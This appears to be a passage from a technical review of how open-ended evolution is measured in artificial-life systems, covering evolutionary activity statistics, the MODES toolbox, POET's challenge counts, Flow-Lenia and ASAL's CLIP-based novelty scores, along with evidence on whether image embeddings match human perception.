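By these statistics, the fossil record belonged to the third class and no known artificial system did. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models to pass this test. In the third model, each square of a 256 by 256 grid holds a fixed 32-bit string called a "host". "Parasites", also 32-bit strings, spread from the centre, and one in ten new parasites has a flipped bit. A new parasite can displace a neighbour if it matches the neighbour's host at least as well as the neighbour does. The number of different parasites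 and their mean activity both grew until Maley stopped the run with the grid half full, and new activity stayed positive.

Maley wrote that "no one would be satisfied" with this model as an example of open-ended evolution, because its products would never surprise anyone. Concluding that the model passed the test also required some extrapolation, because its new activity was rising but hadn't yet overtaken the shadow's when the run ended. Two decades later, Arend Hintze presented another simple system as meeting every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) disputes that claim.

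The statistics can also miss real adaptation. In Maley's second model, strings gained an advantage by being different from their neighbours and lost it as they became common. Many useful novelties therefore disappeared too early to be distinguished from those in the shadow model, and new activity drifted towards zero.

In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon applied the test to Geb, a world of up to 400 agents with evolving neural networks. Geb passed, but Channon then found faults in the test. One is that the shadow drifts away from the real system and stops being a fair control. Another is that a single component that never dies can make mean activity grow forever. Channon's revised test resets the shadow to the real system's state every 1,000 steps, subtracts the shadow's activity from each component separately, and uses the median instead of the mean. Geb passed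 this version too. Channon reports that Stout and Spector then tried to pass the revised test with deliberately unlifelike systems and failed.

Those failures are the best evidence that the revised test is hard to cheat, although it still has a loophole. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues point out in *The MODES Toolbox* that the median still rises if just over half of the components persist unchanged, whatever the others do.

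*A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) examines ToLSim, a world of small agents that move, eat one another and reproduce. It follows the first steps of the method in *A Procedure for Testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024). The components are genes, each of which is one value of one inherited property, such as a speed of 3. Before the shadow was subtracted, total activity over 20 runs of two million steps seemed to grow without limit in 8 runs, levelled off in 4 and was unclear in 8. After it was subtracted, no run passed, and new activity was mostly zero in all 20.

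Even this result is open to question. De Pinho and Sinapayen say that ToLSim might pass if they counted individuals or species instead of genes. They also judged by eye whether each curve was levelling off. Dolson and colleagues warn that such judgements can mislead, and recommend fitting mathematical models to the curve and checking whether the best-fitting one has a limit.

A neutral shadow has no effect on the run, so nothing in the run can evolve to beat it. Another anecdote in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* shows what can happen when a test also decides what survives. Charles Ofria wanted to stop the small self-copying programs in a system called Avida from evolving to copy faster. Avida paused at each mutation, timed the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because some programs escaped deletion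 by not copying themselves when they received the test inputs. A search that keeps the worlds with the highest activity would put similar pressure on the activity statistics.

### The MODES toolbox

The MODES toolbox uses a filter that is easier to program than a shadow. It counts a genome only if the genome still has descendants $t$ generations later, and it ignores the parts of the genome that make no difference to fitness. Dolson and colleagues calculate four numbers from what is left:

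- Change is the number of surviving genomes that were not among the survivors at the previous time point.
- Novelty is the number that were not among the survivors at any earlier time point.
- Complexity is the largest number of useful sites in any one genome.
- Ecology is the Shannon entropy of the mix of genomes, which is high when many kinds are about equally common.

The researcher has to choose the filter's length, $t$. Without selection, a well-mixed population of $N$ asexual individuals takes $2N$ generations on average to descend entirely from one original member. For 1,000 individuals that is 2,000 generations, and it often takes far longer. A shorter filter lets more lucky lineages through, and results from filters of different lengths are hard to compare. The toolbox also needs genomes and a measure of fitness. The Game of Life has neither, so a researcher would first have to decide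 which patterns count as organisms.

A dull system can raise all four numbers. Suppose each organism is a string of bits, its fitness is the number of bits that match a target, and the experimenter regularly replaces the target with a new random string. Change and novelty then never stop. Complexity rises if each target is longer than the last, and ecology is high if many separate niches have their own targets, but a viewer would see only random strings evolving to match other random strings.

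Dolson and colleagues regard open-endedness as a matter of degree and do not claim that the four properties are sufficient for it. They want to learn which features of a system increase or reduce each property. Lisa Soros used an early version of their measures for this purpose on Chromaria, a world of coloured circles that must find a place matching their own colour before they can reproduce. This minimum requirement for reproduction was one of three proposed conditions for open-ended evolution, and removing any of the three reduced both change and novelty. High scores without open-endedness are less of a danger in such a comparison, because nobody is searching for the system that scores highest.

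### Counting solved challenges

*Enhanced POET* (2020), by Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and colleagues, counts challenges instead of organisms. The system generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains agents to cross them. Its measure, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS), counts each new course that is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far and that an agent later solves. The original POET described each course by a few numbers, such as the size of its gaps and stumps, and its count levelled off. In the enhanced version, neural networks generate the terrain, and the count kept rising.

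The count does not require a measure of distance between pictures, and static would not raise it, because no agent could learn to solve static. The researchers still choose the family of courses, the learning method and the scores that mark a course as too easy, too hard or solved. Suppose that every course ends at a gate that opens after a random sequence of 20 left and right steps, with partial credit for each correct step. An untrained agent gets about half the steps right, so the course is neither too easy nor too hard, and a little training solves it. There are more than a million such sequences, and each one could add to the count. Knowing one sequence doesn't help predict the next, so the series of courses would fail the learnability condition of Hughes and colleagues. The count also has no obvious use in Lenia or the Game of Life, where there is nothing to solve.

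### Can any fixed measure settle the matter?

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024) that repairing the formulas will never produce a final one. They build on definitions that *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* attributes to Banzhaf and colleagues. A novelty is a variation if it fits the current model of the system, an innovation if it forces a change in the model, for instance by introducing a new kind of interaction, and a transformation if it requires new concepts. An open-ended system keeps producing innovations and transformations. Every measure depends on a model that specifies what to count, so an open-ended system will sooner or later do something the measure cannot register, which is why they advise studying mechanisms first.

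Stepney and Hickinbotham illustrate the argument with eight long runs of Stringmol. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* describes Stringmol as a system in which strings of program instructions bind to one another and run. The first strings copy other strings one character at a time, with occasional errors. Parasitic strings, which others copy but which copy nothing in return, can then evolve, and an arms race follows. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stepney and Hickinbotham began with general measures such as evolutionary activity, then wrote new ones for particular innovations in the runs.

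So their own method allows for measures, as long as researchers are ready to replace them. The argument rules out a permanent measure that would recognise every future innovation, but it doesn't show that a measure must fail within a given run, which is always finite. Hughes and colleagues reject the pessimistic conclusion and call quantifying open-endedness "both possible and important". The observer in their definition keeps learning, which helps, but its errors are always measured the same way, so an innovation could still fall outside what the observer is trying to predict.

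A measure based on the full list of cell values in a cellular automaton never goes out of date, because the list can describe any pattern. This seems to get round the argument, but as the example of static showed, a distance based on cells doesn't show which differences matter. Categories such as "parasite" do, but a new kind of behaviour can make them obsolete.

The argument also concerns innovations that a measure fails to detect. Maley's parasites show the opposite error, in which a system that hardly innovates gets a high score. Anyone searching for interesting worlds has to worry about undeserved high scores first.

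### Lenia and Flow-Lenia in 2025

In *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, Lorantos and Spector (2025) use three formulas to select Lenia patterns, though they accept that no measure chosen in advance would capture truly open-ended behaviour. A neural network first condenses each pattern into a short list of numbers. The formulas reward patterns whose numbers stay steady over time, differ from the average and have few close neighbours among earlier patterns. A pattern's rank depends on how many earlier patterns are at least as good on all three formulas and better on at least one.

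Lorantos and Spector compared 50 runs of this method with 50 that rewarded steadiness alone. Variety in the final populations was 0.91% higher, and the compressed size of the patterns, which they use to estimate Kolmogorov complexity, was 1.06% lower. Both differences were statistically significant but tiny, and Lorantos and Spector describe the visible differences between individual patterns as subtle. They interpret the fall in complexity as a sign of more modular structure. A rise could just as easily have been interpreted as success, so this measure is a weak test of the method. They left the evolutionary activity test and MODES for future work.

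Flow-Lenia is a version of Lenia in which the total amount of matter stays constant unless the experimenter adds or removes some. Matter carries its own rule settings as it moves, so different "species" can compete in one world. Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Lenia*, and Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, both use a form of evolutionary activity that gives no credit for merely persisting. In the version of Michel and colleagues, $p_i(t)$ is the share of all matter that belongs to species $i$, and the sum includes only the steps at which that share rises:

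$$EA=\sum_i\ \sum_{t:\,p_i(t)>p_i(t-1)}\bigl(p_i(t)-p_i(t-1)\bigr)^2$$

Because the formula squares each change in share, the result depends on how often the program records the shares. A species that grows from nothing to 10% of the matter between two records adds 0.01. If the same growth is spread evenly over ten records, it adds only 0.001 in total. Michel and colleagues found higher values with longer intervals, although the ranking of the rules they compared stayed the same. The formula also gives high scores to pointless swings. Two species that keep trading places between 10% and 90% of the matter would add 0.64 at every exchange.

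Plantec and colleagues compared the plain system with two variants that they expected to encourage evolution. In one, the program regularly removed matter and added new creatures. In the other, creatures lost mass unless they found food. Both variants had significantly higher activity than the plain system. But total mass could change in the variants, and their version of the formula depends on mass. When they divided activity by total mass, the order reversed. They also warn that their definition of a species may be wrong, since it treats even a tiny difference in settings as a new species.

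Michel and colleagues guided a search with seven numbers: activity, the size of a compressed video, and the entropy of the matter at five resolutions. Their program picks a random combination of values as a goal, finds the earlier simulation that came closest, changes its settings slightly and runs it again. They divided each number's range into five parts, which gives 78,125 possible combinations. The search reached 576 of them, while random settings reached 205.

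This shows that the search is good at finding worlds with a wide range of values on the measures it targets. To judge whether the worlds were also more interesting, Michel and colleagues watched videos of them. They saw clusters like bacterial colonies and large patterns that seemed to feed on smaller ones. The most interesting worlds did not have the highest value on any single measure. When the researchers reran 40 of the worlds on larger grids and for longer, total activity and video size both rose, but they generally fell when divided by the number of steps and by the amount of matter or number of cells. Anyone optimising the raw totals could therefore raise them just by using more computing power. Michel and colleagues treat their measures as provisional, and recommend inspecting the worlds after each search and using what they find to redesign the next one.

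## How does an embedding model turn a simulation into a score?

Michel and colleagues used a program to search Flow-Lenia, but they still had to watch videos to find the interesting worlds. ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life) uses CLIP to do part of this work. Kumar and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 and published it in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2025. ASAL can score a world by how well its images match a text, by how much they change during a run, or by how much they differ from the images of other worlds.

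### From parameters to embeddings

Each evaluation begins with a set of parameters θ, such as one life-like rule. A program samples a starting state, applies the step rule many times and renders some of the resulting states as images. CLIP converts each image into an embedding, and a formula combines the embeddings into a score. An optimiser uses the scores to choose the next parameters to try. CLIP stays fixed throughout the search and does not affect what happens inside a simulation.

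*Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) reuses ASAL's version of CLIP. Its software resizes each frame to 224 by 224 pixels, shifts the colour values to the range CLIP expects, and scales the embedding to length 1. The cosine similarity of two embeddings of length 1 equals their dot product, so the formulas below use the dot product.

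This process discards a great deal of information. In Kumar's published example code, one run of Lenia produces eight frames. CLIP reduces each frame from 150,528 colour values to 512 numbers, and the novelty formula then reduces all eight embeddings to a single number. Fine detail may be lost, because this version of CLIP starts by cutting the image into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. If a 64 by 64 grid fills the image, each square covers about nine by nine cells, and a glider takes up roughly a tenth of one square.

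### Matching a prompt

Let $z_t(\theta)$ be the embedding of the frame at time $t$, and let $w_t$ be the embedding of the text that the researcher wants this frame to match. The search looks for the parameters that make the average similarity as high as possible:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_t\bigl[z_t(\theta)\cdot w_t\bigr]$$

The average covers only the times for which the researcher supplied a prompt. When there is only one prompt, Kumar and colleagues compare it with the final frame and ignore the rest of the run. A Particle Life world that looks like a caterpillar in its final frame, at step 1,000, therefore scores just as high even if it was shapeless at step 990 and would fall apart at step 1,010.

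For single prompts in Lenia, Boids and Particle Life, the optimiser is Sep-CMA-ES, a form of artificial evolution. Each round, it draws 16 sets of parameters from a bell-shaped distribution around its current best guess, scores a simulation of each, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the sets that scored well. It also widens or narrows the distribution separately for each parameter. Over 10,000 rounds, it runs 160,000 simulations for one prompt.

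The full version of this algorithm, CMA-ES, also tracks how each pair of parameters should vary together. For Lenia's 3,117 parameters, it would need about 4.9 million numbers to describe the spread, whereas the separable version needs only 3,117. However, the separable version can't learn that two parameters work well only when they rise together.

A researcher can also give a list of prompts for evenly spaced times in the run, such as "one cell" followed by "two cells". Kumar and colleagues do this with neural cellular automata and use a different, gradient-based optimiser called Adam. Every calculation from the network's weights to the score is differentiable, so a program can work out how a small change in each weight would affect the score and adjust all the weights at once. The program keeps a pool of 256 simulation states. In each of a million iterations, it takes eight states, runs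 them for 16 steps and updates the weights.

When a score averages each frame's similarity to its intended prompt, very different worlds can tie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vague double blob has a similarity of 0.30 to both "one cell" and "two cells", so a world that shows nothing else averages 0.30. A world that really goes from one cell to two might have a similarity of 0.30 to the right prompt at each time and 0.25 to the wrong one, and it would also average 0.30. Baid and colleagues describe an optional term that breaks such ties. It compares each frame with all the prompts, and each prompt with all the frames, and rewards worlds in which the intended pairs are more similar than the other pairs.

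Even with this term, the score depends only on how the frames look at the chosen times. If the first cell faded away and two unrelated cells appeared elsewhere, the images could match the prompts as well as a real division would. Kumar and colleagues rely on the substrate to make such shortcuts difficult; in a cellular automaton, for instance, the same local rule has to produce every stage.

### Novelty over time

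The second objective needs no text. For each frame, the program finds the most similar earlier frame in the same run, and the search tries to make this similarity as low as possible on average:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_t\Bigl[\max_{t'<t}\ z_t(\theta)\cdot z_{t'}(\theta)\Bigr]$$

This resembles novelty search with a single nearest neighbour, except that each frame is compared with earlier frames from its own simulation instead of with other candidates. Lower values are better, so the result is easier to read as one minus the average, as Baid and colleagues do.

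Two short runs of four frames each show how the score behaves. Each frame's embedding is an arrow of length 1 in a plane, so a single angle describes it. The first frame has no predecessor, so the average covers the other three.

| Frame | Jumping run: angle | Highest earlier similarity | Steady run: angle | Highest earlier similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | none | 0° | none |
| 2 | 10° | 0.985 | 30° | 0.866 |
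| 3 | 60° | 0.643 | 60° | 0.866 |
| 4 | 15° | 0.996 | 90° | 0.866 |
| One minus the mean | | 0.125 | | 0.134 |

In the jumping run, the second frame barely differs from the first, the third is very different, and the fourth almost repeats the second. In the steady run, every frame is clearly new. A viewer who wanted continuing novelty would much prefer the steady run, but the scores differ by less than 0.01.

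This happens because one minus the cosine of a small angle grows roughly with the square of the angle. The jump of 50 degrees contributes 0.357 to the jumping run's total before averaging, while the step of 10 degrees contributes only 0.015. A late jump can even score higher than steady progress to the same place. Frames at 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees score 0.015, while a world that stays unchanged for three frames and then jumps to 30 degrees scores 0.045, about three times as much.

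Baid and colleagues report fairly low average scores for their Lenia worlds, about 0.04 to 0.06 depending on the prompt. If every frame contributed equally, a score of 0.05 would mean that each frame was about 18 degrees from its closest predecessor. In a plane, a run that kept turning by 18 degrees would be back where it started after 20 steps. With 512 numbers there are many more directions to turn, so a run could continue for far longer.

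Kumar and colleagues report that this formula gave better results in early experiments than one based on the variance of the embeddings. This may be because a world can score well on variance just by repeating itself. If its frames alternate between 0 and 90 degrees, their variance stays high for as long as it runs, even though every frame from the third on exactly repeats an earlier one and adds no novelty.

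Kumar and colleagues applied this objective to life-like cellular automata by brute force. They ran each of the 262,144 rules from 256 random starts for 2,048 steps and sampled 32 time steps per run for the score, which made 67 million runs and more than two billion frames. They left out Lenia and Boids because novelty seemed hard to sustain there in early experiments. They also left out neural cellular automata because they suspected that a substrate that flexible might produce images without meaningful structure.

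For substrates with continuous parameters, Kumar's code uses Sep-CMA-ES to search for novelty as well. Sakana AI also applied the objective to Particle Life++, a version of Particle Life in which the dots change colour, and therefore behaviour, as they interact.

The formula has no term for how a world produces its new frames. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.002 between a rule's novelty score and whether the rule supports self-replication, across the 262,144 rules.

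### Diversity across simulations

The third objective, which Kumar and colleagues call illumination, scores a whole collection of worlds $\theta_0,\dots,\theta_n$ at once. For each world, the program finds the other world whose images are most similar, and the search tries to make these similarities low:

$$\{\theta_0^*,\dots,\theta_n^*\}=\arg\min_{\theta_0,\dots,\theta_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{i,t}\Bigl[\max_{j\neq i}\ z_t(\theta_i)\cdot z_t(\theta_j)\Bigr]$$

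A good collection has no near-duplicates. It may still contain many dull worlds, as long as they are dull in visibly different ways.

The optimiser is a custom genetic algorithm written by Kumar and colleagues. It keeps a collection of 8,192 worlds, whose parameters all start at zero. In each round it copies 32 of them with small random changes and adds the copies to the collection. It then removes the least novel world 32 times, which brings the total back to 8,192. Removing worlds one at a time matters because deleting one of two nearly identical worlds makes the other more novel. Over 100,000 rounds, the algorithm tries 3.2 million changed copies.

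The algorithm's rule for removing worlds differs slightly from the formula. The formula uses only each world's nearest neighbour, but the algorithm removes the world with the smallest average distance to its two nearest neighbours. If distance is one minus cosine similarity, suppose the collection contains two identical worlds that are 60 degrees from everything else. Each has the worst possible value under the formula. But their average distance under the algorithm's rule is 0.25, compared with only 0.015 for a world in the middle of a row spaced 10 degrees apart. The algorithm would therefore thin out the row first and keep both identical worlds. This protects isolated kinds of world from deletion but can leave some duplicates in the collection.

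### Other measurements from the same embeddings

Once every frame has an embedding, researchers can use the embeddings to measure other things. Kumar and colleagues suggest taking an existing formula for a phenomenon and replacing the simulation's state with its embedding. They try four measurements.

One is the speed at which the embedding changes, $\lVert \partial z_t/\partial t\rVert$, which a program can estimate from the distance between successive embeddings. In a Lenia run, this speed levelled off exactly when the world seemed to have stopped changing in any important way, so Kumar and colleagues propose it as a signal to halt the simulation. Speed is different from novelty, because a fast change can lead back to a familiar frame. In the jumping run above, the move from 60 degrees back to 15 degrees covers a distance of 0.77 but ends on a frame that is almost a repeat. An automatic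 halt could also end a run too early if the world pauses before it changes again.

A second measurement shows which parameters matter. Starting from a Particle Life world that matches "a caterpillar", the program varies one parameter at a time and records the standard deviation of the prompt match. The parameter with the largest effect was the strength of the interaction between green and yellow dots, which is critical for forming the caterpillar. This method can miss parameters that matter. If either of two attractions is enough to hold a body together, weakening one changes nothing, so both look unimportant.

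Kumar and colleagues also plot the prompt match against the number of particles. Caterpillars appeared only in worlds with at least 1,000 particles. They connect this to the physicist Philip Anderson's observation that "more is different", meaning that large collections of parts can behave in ways that small ones don't. But the number of particles also affects the picture directly. A few hundred dots may be too sparse for CLIP to match to a caterpillar, even if they organise themselves in the same way. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could draw the dots larger when there are fewer of them.

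For the fourth measurement, the program blends the parameters of two Boids simulations in different proportions and compares the final frame of each blend with the final frame of one of the originals. The blends looked disordered and resembled neither original. Behaviour therefore need not change gradually when the parameters do, which makes this substrate harder to search.

Akhtyrchenko and colleagues needed to compare two whole runs whose timing might differ. Comparing pixels would not work well for this, because the same creature in a different corner would count as a large difference. They instead treat each run as an unordered set of embeddings, $A$ or $B$, and measure how far each frame is from the closest frame of the other run:

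$$d(A,B)=\frac12\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B}(1-a\cdot b)+\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\min_{a\in A}(1-a\cdot b)\right)$$

Two runs that show the same pictures at different times have a distance of 0, and so do a run and its exact reverse. This measure therefore can't distinguish growth from decay. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues use it only after a search has finished. The search maximises an explicit formula for how the variety of local motion changes over time.

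### What the researcher still has to choose

All of these numbers depend on how the renderer draws the simulation. In the Flow-Lenia worlds of Akhtyrchenko and colleagues, each cell carries nine internal values that influence how matter moves. The renderer multiplies the amount of matter in a cell by the first three of these values to get red, green and blue, and sets any negative result to zero. CLIP therefore gets no direct information about the other six values, and matter whose first three values are all negative looks black, like empty space.

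In neural cellular automata, the numbers in a cell have no obvious meaning as colours, so Kumar and colleagues let the search adjust the renderer too. This makes a good score harder to explain, because the search may have changed how the world behaves or only how it looks. They point out that, in the extreme case, a substrate whose parameters were all the pixels of a video could show anything but would be useless for studying emergence.

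The choice of frames also changes the novelty score. If a run's embedding turns steadily from 0 to 90 degrees, four evenly spaced frames give a score of 0.134, while seven give only 0.034, because each frame is closer to the one before. Novelty scores are comparable only if the runs have the same length and sampling. Kumar's example code uses eight frames per run and the published search used 32, so their scores are not comparable.

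Sampling can also hide or exaggerate movement. Taking 32 evenly spaced frames from 2,048 steps of a life-like automaton leaves 64 steps between frames, so any pattern that repeats every two, four or eight steps looks frozen. A lone glider moves 16 cells diagonally between frames. On a 64 by 64 grid whose opposite edges join, it returns to its starting position after four frames, so the last 28 frames only repeat the first four.

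A researcher must also decide how many runs to score for each set of parameters. The life-like search averaged over 256 starts, but the search for single prompts used one. Using one start may matter little in Lenia, where the search sets the starting pattern, but it could matter more in Particle Life, where the dots start in random positions. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues tested 30 random rules in a version of Flow-Lenia with random mutations, and ran each rule eight times from each of four starting states. Measured by CLIP distance, runs with the same rule and starting state soon differed about as much as runs with different rules. In such a substrate, a score from one run may be a poor measure of the rule.

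The experimenter also chooses the prompt, and some prompts describe things that a still image can't show. Sakana AI lists "a self-replicating pattern" among its Lenia prompts, but CLIP receives one frame at a time, so it can score only whether a frame looks like replication. Baid and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both suggest replacing CLIP with a model that takes in several frames at once. Sakana AI also acknowledges that the method needs to improve before text descriptions alone can produce truly fascinating worlds.

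Finally, the researcher has to choose the embedding model. Kumar and colleagues also try DINOv2, which was trained on images without text, so it can supply embeddings for the novelty and diversity objectives but can't compare an image with a prompt. Each model measures similarity in its own way, learned from pictures that mostly have little in common with cellular automata. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues warn that distances between such unfamiliar images may be noisy or reflect visual features that have little to do with how the simulation works.

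## Why expect a model's embedding space to resemble human perception?

If distances between unfamiliar images can be noisy, as Akhtyrchenko and colleagues warn, a researcher needs some reason to trust them. Kumar and colleagues offer an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A world is open-ended only for some observer, so a score has to include one. In ASAL, the embedding model "embodies the observer".
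2. The observer who matters is a person, because researchers want worlds that people will find interesting.
3. Models that learn from huge numbers of photographs, and in CLIP's case from captions too, come to treat images as alike roughly when people do.
4. A frame that lies far from every earlier frame in the model's space will therefore look new to a person.

The definition by Hughes and colleagues already includes an observer, and choosing a human one is a decision about the purpose of the search. The argument depends mainly on the claim that models and people agree about which images are alike, and ASAL needs a strong version of that claim. The agreement must extend beyond photographs to frames of a simulation, because those are what the model compares. It must also extend beyond nearly identical images to very different ones, because a search for novelty rewards frames that are far from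 all earlier ones.

### Damaged photographs

The oldest evidence that Kumar and colleagues cite is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). Zhang, Isola and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two altered versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. The alterations included noise, blur, colour shifts and flaws that image-processing programs introduce. Across 484,000 judgements, distances between the internal activations of neural networks predicted people's choices far better than the standard formulas for image similarity did. The best networks trained without human labels did as well as networks trained to classify photographs, but a network with random weights did much worse. The agreement therefore seems to come from learning about images, not just from the network's design.

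Zhang and colleagues used small patches so that people would judge low-level features instead of content. Deciding which of two damaged copies is closer to an original is very different from deciding whether a simulation has produced a new kind of creature. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether measuring perceptual similarity requires deep networks, and cites evidence that features from better classifiers can be worse at predicting it. Kumar and colleagues also cite DreamSim, for which Fu and colleagues (2023) used synthetic images to learn further aspects of human visual similarity.

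### The odd one out

Psychologists study larger differences with odd-one-out tests, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that least resembles the other two. For a model, researchers find the two pictures with the most similar embeddings and count the third as the odd one out. Random guessing matches a person's answer a third of the time.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used existing judgements of this kind about THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 objects. They also gathered a new set of judgements, called Levels, from 473 people. Levels includes coarse comparisons between pictures from broadly different categories, fine comparisons between pictures from a single category, and comparisons that test whether people and models notice the boundary between categories.

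The table shows how often a model's answer matched the majority human answer, before and after extra training on human-like judgements. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. A model can score higher than that because the majority answer varies less than one person's answer.

| Comparison | Models before extra training | Models after extra training | One person against the majority |
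|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Before the extra training, most models were good at detecting category boundaries but poor at coarse comparisons. The weakest did little better than chance, and even the best, DINOv2, fell 4.5 points short of a typical person. The generative models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only about as well as the better image models, or slightly better. The models' uncertainty about coarse and fine comparisons had little relation to how long people took to decide.

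The models agreed with people most about whether two pictures belonged to the same category, and least about how pictures from distant categories relate. This is a problem for a novelty score, because a search for novelty depends heavily on large distances between embeddings.

Extra training can reduce this weakness. Muttenthaler and colleagues first applied a linear transformation to one model's embeddings so that they predicted the THINGS judgements. They used the adjusted model to answer many new odd-one-out questions about photographs, then trained other models to reproduce its answers. The resulting AligNet models are public, so a researcher could use one instead of CLIP for ASAL's novelty and diversity objectives. But the human judgements behind them are about photographs of familiar objects, so the improvement may not carry over to Lenia.

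### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the choice of model may matter little, because models may be converging on similar representations. They take this idea from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data and for different goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough model of either should recover the same underlying reality.

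Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to reach the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also show what some models would converge on in an idealised world. Suppose a model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. With enough data, the dot product of two embeddings becomes

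$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together and $c$ is a constant. If two things each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, the fraction is 50 and its natural logarithm is 3.9. If they appear together only by chance, the logarithm is 0. When every event has exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures and words, so both kinds of model learn the same similarities.

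The hypothesis offers little assurance about artificial life. A frame from an unexplored Lenia world has never occurred alongside anything in the training data, so there are no probabilities to put into the formula. The model still produces an embedding, but only by extrapolating from other images.

Models could resemble each other without resembling people, but Huh and colleagues argue that the convergence extends to people because brains and networks face the same problem of finding structure in images and sounds. For example, they derived one map of colours from how often colours occur together in images and another from language models, and both resembled the layout of colours in human perception. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared image networks with scans of human brains. The dimensions that many networks shared were also the most similar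 to brain activity, and reducing each network to fewer than ten of them barely lowered its similarity to the brain.

Chen and Bonner's result supports the claim that ordinary training produces some human-like structure. But ASAL's distance formula uses all 512 dimensions of CLIP's embedding. If CLIP's resemblance to human perception also depends on a small number of dimensions, a search could raise the novelty score by changing other dimensions that mean little to a viewer.

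### Tests of the hypothesis

For their main evidence, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the ten most similar pictures according to an image model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many items appeared on both lists. More capable language models agreed better with image models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or an average of 1.6 shared items out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

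*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports the hypothesis, reporting that vision and language models converge on shared meanings that reflect fine distinctions in human judgement. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that the agreement is only coarse. In a small collection, both models may choose the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the image model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the photograph's caption with another about the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between the two models' lists of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 as the collection grew.

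The agreement between images and text stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, so the two kinds of model do agree about broad categories. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) defend part of the original claim in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* With clean, informative captions, language models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge still agreed better with an image model (correlation 0.66 across 21 models). The best pairs of image and text models had agreement scores a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

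Most of this dispute concerns agreement between pictures and text, whereas ASAL's novelty score compares pictures only with other pictures. The high agreement between image models is therefore encouraging for ASAL, but Muttenthaler and colleagues found that models with different training goals organised images quite differently until the extra training made them more similar. Agreement between image models also can't rule out a mistake they all share.

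Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions to measure how much agreement arises by chance. They found that wider and deeper networks get higher agreement scores even when there is no real relationship. After they corrected for this, image and language models still agreed about which items were neighbours, but no longer about how far apart those neighbours were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that shared neighbours are weak evidence for the much stronger claim of a common representation.

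ASAL's novelty score depends on the distances between embeddings. In the earlier example of two short runs, the steady run scored 0.134 and the jumping run 0.125. If a second model's embeddings made the jump 55 degrees instead of 50, with everything else unchanged, every frame would keep the same nearest neighbour, but the jumping run's score would rise to about 0.148, above the steady run's. A model's nearest neighbours can therefore match people's judgements of which earlier frame is most similar, while its scores still rank the runs differently.

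### From photographs to abstract shapes

Nearly all of this evidence comes from photographs, while a frame of the Game of Life is a grid of black and white squares. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (Pajot, Morfoisse et al., 2026) tested image models on simpler images. In its first experiment, people looked for the odd shape among quadrilaterals, and the speed and accuracy of their answers showed how different each pair of shapes looked. For the best networks, distances between 11 quadrilaterals correlated at nearly 0.9 with these human differences. A model based on a list of properties, such as right angles and parallel sides, reached 0.68.

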